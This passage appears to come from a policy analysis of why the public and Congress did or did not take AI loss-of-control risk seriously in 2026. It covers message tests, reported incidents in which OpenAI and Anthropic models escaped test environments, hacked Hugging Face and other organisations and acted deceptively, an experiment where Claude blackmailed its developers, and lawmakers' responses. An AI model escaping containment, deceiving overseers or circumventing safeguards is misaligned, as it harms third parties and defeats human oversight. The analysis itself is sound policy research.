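index = 100 × (score − zero point) ÷ (top score − zero point).

If zero is the lowest point on the scale, which is 1, extinction gets

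100 × 3.30 ÷ 3.60 ≈ 92.

If zero is the average of people who read no argument, say 4.25, extinction gets

100 × 0.05 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 14.

These ratings are invented, and Social Change Lab may have built its index differently. The second zero point makes more sense for judging what an argument adds. Even with it, an index of 14 could reflect a tiny or a huge absolute gap between the best and worst arguments. A campaigner would need to know how many more people signed something after each argument than after none.

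More than a quarter of the trial's participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total doesn't show which arguments persuaded them. If each participant read only one of the eleven arguments, about 315 people read each one. The difference in signing rates between any two arguments would then have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so even a difference large enough to be useful could be hard to detect.

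The rankings also depend on which options each study included. Neither Seismic's 18 messages nor Clearer Thinking's 16 problems included the environment, so the issue that came first in the British trial could not have come first in either American study. Job loss came first in Seismic's test, fourth in Clearer Thinking's survey and well behind the environment in Britain. Extinction or superintelligence came near the bottom in all three studies, which makes that low ranking more believable than any single score.

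### Being worried and being willing to act

People are often most worried by one harm but more willing to act on another. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. In the lab's trial of willingness to act, however, the environment ranked first.

The same gap appears in the United States with concern about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues held focus groups in which people cared deeply about losing work to AI but seldom connected it with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Their concern was personal and immediate, as the near-harm strategy requires, but it didn't lead them to demand government action.

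Data centers are less dramatic than extinction, but people can take concrete action against them. A company that wants to build one needs planning permission, a zoning decision and often a water permit, and local officials can refuse. In Seattle, residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium, according to ZNetwork. The same article cites a 2026 Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, while 53% opposed living near a nuclear power plant. Nuclear power was the classic example of a dreaded technology in the 1970s, so the most dreaded technology doesn't always draw the strongest opposition.

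Another possible explanation for extinction's low scores is that people believe the danger is real but see no official to write to and no decision to block. If so, making the warning more concrete would help less than adding a request that an ordinary person can carry out. The trials could not separate these explanations, because the arguments differed both in how concrete they were and in whether they gave people something to do.

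The gap also limits what the Zurich experiments can contribute. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they supported, and would sign, a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article reports only beliefs about capability, likelihood and impact. Signing a petition in a paid online study is also very different from joining a campaign. Social Change Lab warned in its Manifund funding proposal that messages that work in controlled settings might not mobilize people in the real world.

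### A real incident in the middle of the argument

A campaign could cover both near and distant harms by starting with one and moving on to the other. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the US research firm Engagious, describes an attempt to do this in the summer of 2026. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. Engagious tested its script on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

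The script began with current problems, including jobs, data centers and harm to children, then turned to catastrophic risks and proposed regulation. In the first round, in late July, it supported its claims about catastrophic risks with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

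Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect. Participants in July had dismissed the future risks as scaremongering, but new groups in August took them seriously. The August participants also brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and other films, partly because the new script said that the danger sounded like Hollywood. The comparison doesn't seem to have made them dismiss the danger.

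This is some of the best evidence that a lack of precedent keeps concern low. Clearer Thinking's longer descriptions of a hypothetical danger had little effect, while describing something that had happened apparently had a large one. Trippenbach and colleagues make a related point about nuclear war, an existential threat that did mobilize people. They argue that viewers of the 1983 film *The Day After* already knew the images of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

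But the dial tests were focus groups, not an experiment. Different people attended the two rounds, Engagious changed other parts of the script as well, and AI was in the news between them. The firm also recommends starting with current problems to earn credibility for the rest, but its tests provide even less evidence for that because every group heard the current problems first. The incident might have worked just as well without them.

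### Whether to lead with near harms

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for leading with near-term harms. They say that when few voters care about an issue, interest groups and officials largely decide it, and AI companies have powerful lobbyists. They therefore argue that campaigners should win voters' attention by talking about AI's effects on jobs and children, and that the resulting "policy demand" would also support measures against the gravest risks.

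The first half of this argument has reasonable support. Existential risk did worst in the message test, and many Americans worry about jobs and children. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of prominent extinction warnings, then rose when stories about chatbots and suicide appeared in August 2025. The second half depends on people who join a campaign over one harm also supporting rules against another, and these results don't test that.

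Skeptics reply that each harm has its own remedies. ZNetwork says that campaigners against data centers most often win by stopping individual projects or securing moratoria or bans. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, residents and their allies in parliament made Meta abandon an enormous data center, and the government then confined such facilities to two sites. In Uruguay, Google went ahead with its data center after agreeing to make it smaller and not to cool it with water. Campaigners in both countries got much of what they wanted, but cooling a data center without drinking water doesn't make the AI models trained there easier to shut down. Fewer data centers might slow AI development and leave more time for safety research, unless companies build them somewhere else.

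How much this objection matters depends on how many recruits would support rules about loss of control. Suppose, taking the British index literally, that an environmental message brings in 100 campaigners for every 14 brought in by a message about extinction. If all 14 press for independent testing and a reliable way to shut AI systems down, the environmental message produces more supporters of these measures only if more than 14 of its 100 recruits also press for them.

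That seems achievable, at least if survey support counts. Participants in the first Engagious round backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Three were government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", all relevant to loss of control. Conservatives remained wary of regulation in general but were more receptive to specific measures. These results are probably the strongest evidence for the near-harm strategy, because they suggest that people don't have to accept the whole loss-of-control scenario to support precautions against it. They don't show that people would campaign for a kill switch, or keep asking for one after winning a dispute over water.

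Andrew Ng (2026), in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, also raises an objection about honesty. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he strongly disagrees with them, but he objects to organizations that survey the public for whatever message will turn it against AI. He also thinks the environmental effects of data centers have already been badly exaggerated. Someone whose real worry is loss of control, but who campaigns on water use because it scored 100, would be open to this criticism. The objection applies less to a coalition whose members each argue for what they believe.

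A London march in February 2026 brought together such a coalition. PauseAI, which worries mainly about extinction, organized it with Pull the Plug, a new group whose founders include a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer puts the crowd at about 300, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Data centers and water were among the subjects marchers raised most often. The larger crowd suggests that the two camps can work together. However, AI had also become a bigger story in the meantime, and 300 people is a small protest for London.

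The other reply to the near-harm strategy is that lawmakers are a different audience from voters. A voter has little influence over what an AI company does and may reasonably prefer to fight a data center down the road, whereas a member of a national parliament can propose a law and is supposed to think about unlikely disasters. ControlAI's signatures show that some politicians will publicly support a statement about extinction. But the group never gave comparable briefings about jobs or children, so nobody knows whether those subjects would have won more support or less. Congressional staffers who heard about several AI risks in 2023 were often more interested in deepfakes.

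Seismic, Social Change Lab, Engagious and the Zurich researchers all studied the general public. Their results are relevant to an advocate who wants voters to pressure a legislature, but an advocate with 45 minutes with a minister should use them more cautiously. The minister might be more receptive to a message about jobs and still have no reason to ask whether anyone can switch the system off.

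## How Congress reacted to the AI incidents and warnings of 2026

In July and August 2026, two AI companies disclosed that systems they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. Before then, an official who asked for a precedent for loss of control would mostly have heard about laboratory experiments. If the lack of a precedent was keeping concern low, Congress should have paid little attention before July, much more soon after, and gradually less as people forgot. The year was a natural but imperfect test of this hypothesis, because a researcher's dramatic resignation and an election campaign followed within weeks.

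### Concern before the incidents

Some members of Congress were worried well before July 2026. At a 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a loss of control by any country could produce an independent superintelligent actor. Her colleague Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collects these remarks and welcomes them cautiously. Washington had a similar burst of interest in spring 2023, and in the week of the hearing Congress seemed ready to block state AI regulation for ten years.

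On April 16, 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Dave Min, reports that Republican Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Democrat Maxwell Frost said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible guardrails. Other members raised more immediate problems, such as pornographic deepfakes and federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots.

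These members already had some concrete examples. One member at the 2025 hearing mentioned an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model had blackmailed its developers. At the roundtable, many members worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which was so good at hacking that the company had restricted it to selected customers. Members who attend AI hearings are also probably more interested in AI than the rest of Congress. The two meetings show that some members became concerned without a real incident, but they aren't enough to tell how most members felt.

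### The disclosures and the first letters

In mid-July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. On July 21, OpenAI said that two of its own models were responsible and had escaped a closed environment during a test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its models had left a test environment and hacked another organization. In a letter to the House speaker, Rep. Greg Casar and his co-signers complained that Anthropic had failed to detect the incidents for months.

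On July 29, Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for a hearing (Common Dreams, *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*). On August 3, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its records and stop this kind of testing until it could show that it could contain the models (Knowles, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*, 2026).

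A week later, 29 House members signed a letter to OpenAI and 22 signed one to Anthropic, according to The Next Web. Casar and 18 colleagues also asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026)).

All of this happened at least four weeks before the September resignation that alarmed Congress, so the resignation could not have caused it. The obvious cause is the incidents, which every letter cites. But the reaction was modest, since the 29 signatories made up less than 7% of the House and members of Congress often write to companies.

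Most of these officials also treated the incidents as security failures by particular companies. The attorneys general raised possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law. In September, Casar wrote that OpenAI's reply had revealed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices" (Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026)). Treating the incidents this way resembles describing AI as a malfunctioning product.

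The incidents also matched the loss-of-control scenario only in part. OpenAI's models got around their restrictions to do well on a test, which is close to the scenario's fourth step. But Knowles reports that OpenAI has since deactivated the more capable, unreleased model, so a skeptical official could reasonably conclude that people had stayed in charge. The Anthropic incidents come somewhat closer to the fifth step, because people can't correct a problem until they notice it.

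### Why a small accident can cause great alarm

The damage at Hugging Face was limited. Knowles reports that the intruders reached a few internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no changes to its public models or software. An official who judged the danger by the harm done would have had little reason to act.

Slovic argued in a 1987 article in *Science* that people often respond to an accident more strongly than its harm alone would suggest because they can take it as a signal of how likely similar or worse accidents are. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody, yet it led to stricter regulation and lasting damage to the whole industry. Slovic expected the largest effects from accidents involving hazards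 that people both dread and see as unknown.

This may help explain why unfamiliarity had almost no relation to perceived risk in the 1978 ratings and the Italian survey. Slovic's argument is about what happens after an accident. People might not worry much about an unfamiliar technology while it works, but learn more from its first failure because they know so little about it.

Casar and his co-signers wrote on August 10 that the incidents were serious in themselves and might also be "the canary in the coal mine" for much worse problems.

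How strong a signal an accident should be depends on what else could have caused it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that current AI systems tend to get around any restriction that blocks a task. If they do, the official expects a break-in like this one within a year with a probability of 50%, and if they don't, with a probability of 5%. After the break-in, the official's 10% should rise to

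(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53.

Now suppose the official believes that companies secure their tests so badly that a break-in would have a 30% chance even if AI systems had no such tendency. The same news should then raise the 10% only to

(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 0.16.

These numbers are invented, but they show how two sensible officials could read the same report and end up with very different levels of concern. They also show why blaming an accident on ordinary carelessness is reassuring, at least about the technology.

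### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he gave up his Anthropic equity and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several former colleagues publicly backed him, including Evan Hubinger, who wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

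Lawmakers responded within days. Rozen reported for Reuters that the reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and that it included lawmakers who seldom take a forceful part in debates about AI, such as Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates federal funding. Among Republicans, Ted Cruz spoke on television about legislation on "catastrophic risks," and Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress on AI.

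Solender counts dozens of members, mostly Democrats, who called for urgent action. That isn't clearly more than the 29 who signed Casar's letter a month earlier. The bigger change was in who spoke and what they said. Members mainly asked for logs and explanations in August, but in September many asked for new laws and some talked about human extinction.

Coxon had an advantage over company chiefs, because a researcher who gives up equity and leaves the industry has nothing to sell. But other insiders had warned the public earlier, and their warnings should have had a similar effect if a credible insider were enough.

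### How reactions build on one another

In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues proposed a framework called the social amplification of risk. Most people learn of an accident secondhand, from scientists, journalists, campaigners and officials, who choose what to pass on and add their own interpretations. Their choices can make the danger seem larger or smaller. The public and institutions then respond, for example with lawsuits or new rules, and news of these responses can start the process again.

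The events of 2026 fit this description well. OpenAI published a fuller account of the Hugging Face incident on August 26, the same day the AI evaluator METR published its investigation, according to the footnotes to a letter from Rep. Greg Casar. Two weeks later, Coxon's posts spread rapidly on X, and his colleagues' replies drew more news coverage. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on September 9, urging them to pass AI safety legislation. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with it within hours.

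The social amplification framework is useful for describing this sequence, but the sequence can't confirm it. If Congress had ignored the incidents, that would have counted as attenuation, the framework's term for making a risk seem smaller. The word "amplification" can also suggest that the reaction was exaggerated. Judging whether it was requires an independent estimate of the danger, and experts disagree widely about how great the danger is.

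### What lawmakers said, and when they acted

Lawmakers' own explanations only partly help to separate the effect of the incidents from that of Coxon's warning, and the dates complicate most of those explanations.

| Action | Reason given | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's letters, August 10 | The incidents | None from Coxon, who resigned four weeks later |
| Hawley's investigation of OpenAI, September 9 | "New, disturbing evidence" about the Hugging Face incident | It began seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure and one day after Coxon's announcement |
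| Hawley and Blumenthal's request for a vote on their bill, mid-September | The incidents "removed lingering doubts" | They had introduced the bill a year earlier |
| Bill by Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune | Coxon's resignation, according to unnamed sources | Thune said in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while" |

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, explained his investigation of OpenAI in a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). New evidence had emerged by then, including OpenAI's August report and later reports that its agents had made wider attempts to evade safeguards. But Hawley also used recent warnings about existential risk to support his case (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Senators from both parties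 question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), likewise describes lawmakers as citing the incident while apparently also responding to Coxon.

Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that rogue agents had removed lingering doubts about such systems' ability to "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure" (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This is the clearest statement by any lawmaker in support of the no-precedent hypothesis. However, the two senators had few doubts themselves, since their 2025 bill already covered loss of control, so they were probably describing colleagues whose votes they needed. The doubts also concerned cyberattacks, a much smaller danger than extinction.

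Cruz worked on his bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. LaCasse cites sources who told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, but Thune's remark to Reuters in July implies that the work began earlier. Both could be partly true if the resignation persuaded the senators to hurry. People involved in negotiations also have a reason to link a bill to that week's biggest story.

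### Why one sequence of events can't separate the causes

Suppose someone had counted how many members of Congress mentioned loss of control each week and found 5 before July, 15 in August and 60 after Coxon resigned. One explanation is that the incidents added 10 members and Coxon added 45, and would have done so in any year. Another is that Coxon alone would have added only 5, and the other 40 took the warning seriously because of the incidents. Both explanations fit the numbers, so choosing between them would require knowing how Congress would have reacted to Coxon if the incidents had never happened.

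The earlier staff warnings are the nearest substitute. They came from similar people at the same companies and drew a narrower reaction. This favors the second explanation, that the incidents may have provided an example of the danger and Coxon an interpretation of what it could lead to. But the earlier warnings also differed in other ways, such as how many colleagues supported them and how close the next election was.

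Media attention is hard to treat as a competing explanation because these causes reached lawmakers through the media. In August, most participants in Engagious's dial tests had not heard of the Hugging Face incident, so it was unlikely to come to mind as an example. Heavy coverage in September made both the incident and the resignation familiar. An analysis that compared only weeks with equal coverage would therefore remove much of the effect it was meant to measure. Coverage can still have its own effect, for instance if a member responds mainly because reporters keep asking for comment.

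The midterm elections on November 3 gave politicians another reason to speak. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told Politico that AI was consistently among the top issues voters raised with him, according to LaCasse. In an early summer poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, though attention could have risen since then, and people who talk to their congressman are not a random sample. Some Democrats also used the warnings to criticize Republicans for inaction.

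A simple version of the election explanation, in which politicians spoke up to save their own seats, doesn't fit the senators very well. Rozen names six who called for rules, discussed legislation or questioned OpenAI that week: Cruz, Hawley, Murray, Blumenthal, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. None of them was up for reelection in 2026. With about a third of the Senate's seats on the ballot, six senators chosen at random would all be off it about

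(2/3)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.09,

or 9% of the time, so this could be a coincidence. The six may also have been thinking about their parties' chances or their own later campaigns. Rozen describes Murphy and Kelly as possible presidential candidates in 2028.

Researchers could narrow the possibilities by collecting every member's public statements by date and comparing senators who were on the ballot with those who weren't. They could also study parliaments in countries with no election that autumn, where lawmakers had read about the same incidents and the same resignation. Neither comparison would fully separate the effect of the incidents from that of Coxon's resignation, since both became world news in the same order everywhere. Surveying officials every few weeks would have helped separate them, but the Institute for Security and Technology closed its survey on July 15, just before the disclosures.

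### Lawmakers who were not alarmed

The senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously that "I think he's wrong" about Coxon, and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. A real incident and a resignation made at personal sacrifice did not make talk of extinction believable to this lawmaker. Advocates may not hear the objection put so bluntly in meetings.

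The same lawmaker rejected the worst scenario but still supported creating a special House committee on AI, partly because other committees' staff would then not have to learn so much about the subject.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that Congress couldn't ignore the realities of AI, but he also wanted AI "to flourish" and called for careful policymaking. He had co-sponsored a bill with the Democrat Ted Lieu to require a human-operated "kill switch" for powerful AI systems. Lieu had earlier doubted whether fear of AI justified legislation without a specific harm to prevent. By September 2026 he was describing a specific requirement that people be able to turn off agents that go rogue. This shift fits the idea that an incident makes the danger concrete, although the bill was already pending when Coxon resigned.

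Speaker Johnson opposed emergency action. He told CNN on September 13 that if Congress raced to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China," eNCA reports. He may have accepted that AI could escape control and still considered losing to China the greater danger. He preferred to meet with AI executives, and *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that he favored a "partnership" with their companies.

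President Trump went further, writing on his social network on September 14 that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX." He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Trump's position on AI regulation appears to have changed little after the disclosures. In June, before any of them, he signed an executive order asking companies to share new AI systems with the government for evaluation before a wider release. The Next Web reported in August that he wanted guardrails and worried about their effect on competition with China. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump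 warns against robust regulations...*).

Trump's position in November was therefore close to his position in August, and the "hoax" post looks more like a departure from it than a starting point. In that post, he was arguing against industry leaders who had just called for regulation, which may explain some of its force. It is unclear from his public remarks whether he thought loss of control was any more plausible at the end of the year than at the beginning.

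### What had become law by December

By early December, Congress had passed no law to regulate the most advanced AI systems. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had no timetable for voting on proposals from Hawley, Bernie Sanders and John Kennedy (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The House had only four days in session between mid-September and the election. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before then was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

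California did more than Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI safety laws around the time of Coxon's resignation, according to LaCasse. One creates a system of independent organizations to assess new AI models, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither requires a kill switch. State legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so the 2026 incidents did not prompt them but may have made them easier to pass.

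The White House relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) discusses in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...*. On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters (December 2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This went further than Trump's September post suggested, but a company that broke its promise would not break the law.

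Interest in the subject continued after the election, which suggests that campaigning was not its only cause. A coalition of 26 attorneys general, including at least one Republican, had urged Congress to regulate AI in a September 23 letter that cited the escaped agents (Connecticut Daily Intel (2026), in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). In mid-November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, blaming a lack of safeguards for the Hugging Face hack (CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). Such lawsuits make it harder to test whether concern fades as people forget an incident, because each new filing reminds them of it. Less than five months had also passed since OpenAI's disclosure, a short time in which to forget such an event.

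In December, two Democrats and Moran announced a House caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, doubted that much would come of the new interest, because AI companies help fund politicians' campaigns.

The proposals had become more specific by then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced systems, and let the government block dangerous ones.

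| Bill | Main sponsor | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Government approval before a company can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Democrat, with Republican and Democratic colleagues | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

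The SAFE AI Act seems to respond to both the incidents and Coxon's warning. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. It would also let the government limit the pace of AI development and require human oversight of it, which addresses the race to build self-improving systems. But researchers had been proposing both kinds of rule for years, so neither event necessarily inspired the draft.

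Hashim and colleagues consider these bills a real advance on politicians' vague statements that something must be done. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which should make a vote more likely. But the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. Apart from the power to issue emergency orders, most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment, which would be the middle of 2028 even if it became law in January 2027.

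## Explanations other than risk perception

The institute that surveyed national security practitioners thinks many officials who already consider the risk of AI loss of control unacceptable are not acting on it. If so, low perceived risk is not the only obstacle to action.

Other factors could produce the same inaction. Officials may have sound reasons to doubt the danger, lack staff who can assess it, gain more by not acting, or disagree along party lines about the remedy.

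### Following the experts who doubt it

An official who gives loss of control little weight may be following one side of an expert dispute. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, argues for dealing with other problems first. It grants that a superintelligent system with a badly specified goal might fight attempts to stop it. But it considers such systems remote, because larger training runs were bringing smaller gains and AI agents seemed nowhere near doing research as well as an ordinary human technician. In a survey it cites, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Since resources are limited, the commentary concludes, policymakers should devote most of their time to more urgent harms. (Meta donates to Brookings,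 which says that donations did not influence the findings.)

The claims about slow progress have not held up well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and note rapid progress on AI research tasks whose results are easy to check. They still see a large gap on open-ended research, where expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced in their first tests.

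These three researchers also give officials a reason for calm that holds even if AI progresses quickly. They argue that AI's effects on society will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by the technology itself. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want many defenses against AI risks, with society's resilience at the center and alignment as only one of them. An official who understood loss-of-control scenarios and agreed with the researchers might fund backup systems and rank loss of control low in a survey.

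AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an earlier version of this view, argues that the most aggressive users of AI set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. AI companies can use their own latest models immediately, without an approval process like a hospital's. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a system could become uncontrollable inside the company that built it, before slower institutions had a chance to hold it back. The break-ins of 2026 did start in company tests, though they did little damage.

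Experts also disagree about individual steps in the causal chain. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 35% of 111 AI experts agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. ControlAI's briefers treated the belief that people can always turn AI off as a gap in parliamentarians' understanding, but about a third of these experts held it too. Even so, 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only a tenth of the people invited took part, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

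Researchers who take the danger seriously may still worry more about something else. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk, 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, and 10.6% mentioned malicious use.

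Expectations about the pace of progress also make a large difference to estimates of AI risk. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050. The median answer was 1% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 5% if rapid. Two officials who agree about how very capable systems would behave could still give estimates five times apart because they expect different rates of progress.

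Officials have no expert consensus to rely on about the likelihood of loss of control. Experts' views vary widely, according to a major scientific review described in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that people who give a probability of "doom" define it differently. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society.

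If officials' doubts come from experts, those doubts should shift when the experts change their minds, and a more vivid story should have little effect. In the AI Impacts poll of the public, an appeal to expert opinion lowered people's estimates, which fits this explanation. No one appears to have published a study in which officials heard such an appeal or were asked which experts they trust.

### Waiting for better evidence

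Some experts would treat loss of control differently from other unlikely disasters. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before more measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no observation today can settle whether one will happen.

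Uncertainty of this kind doesn't make a danger smaller on average. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that the loss-of-control scenario is impossible, and that otherwise it has a 10% chance of happening. The overall probability is

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05,

the same as for an ordinary 5% risk. What changes is the value of waiting. If two years of research would reveal which possibility is true, and precautions would still work by then, the official could avoid paying for useless ones. If the answer comes only when a system has already escaped control, waiting gains nothing. Astronomers had seven years to measure the asteroid's path, but nobody knows how long AI researchers have.

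The AI Futures Project objects that forecasts of nuclear war are not much more solid. On one forecasting site, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The Project also notes that in early March 2020, some people considered a global COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to prepare for because the argument for it still rested on assumptions.

Officials who are waiting for evidence would be expected to support testing and reporting but put off stricter limits, while those who find the danger absurd would be expected to support neither. Much of what American governments did in 2026 fits the first pattern, including the White House agreement on outside auditors and California's register of AI auditors. But these measures have several kinds of supporters. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) presents transparency, independent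 audits, and keeping AI from running critical systems on its own as policies that both sides of the expert dispute can accept. Companies that want to avoid tougher rules might also accept transparency and audits.

### Staff and technical advice

Judging such a dispute takes expertise that many legislators' offices lack. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1974 until House Speaker Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995. The office gave independent advice on subjects from acid rain to polygraph tests. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues that Congress now has few trustworthy sources of information outside industry. Moran writes for the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, and wants Congress to rebuild the office.

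Demand for advice exceeds supply. Wagstaff (2025), in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, counts 36 congressional science fellows for about 90 openings. Wagstaff, a computer scientist, held one of these fellowships in Senator Mark Kelly's office.

If limited capacity is the problem, it should also hold back other AI bills, including those that have nothing to do with loss of control. Wagstaff worked on a modest bill to teach consumers about AI and had to find a Republican to lead it with Kelly. Some offices were busy with another AI topic, one asked whether the bill could cost nothing, and one pointed out that Kelly wasn't on the right committee. Kelly and Republican Mike Rounds introduced it in July 2024. A combined version returned in May 2025 with no money attached, and it was still waiting for the committee that July. Disbelief in a catastrophe can't explain that delay,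 and neither can technical ignorance, since the obstacles were mostly money, committee seats and competing projects.

Some members of Congress were also aware of the subject. In late 2023, the Senate held nine private forums on AI, each with more than 20 experts, and one forum covered "risks and doomsday scenarios".

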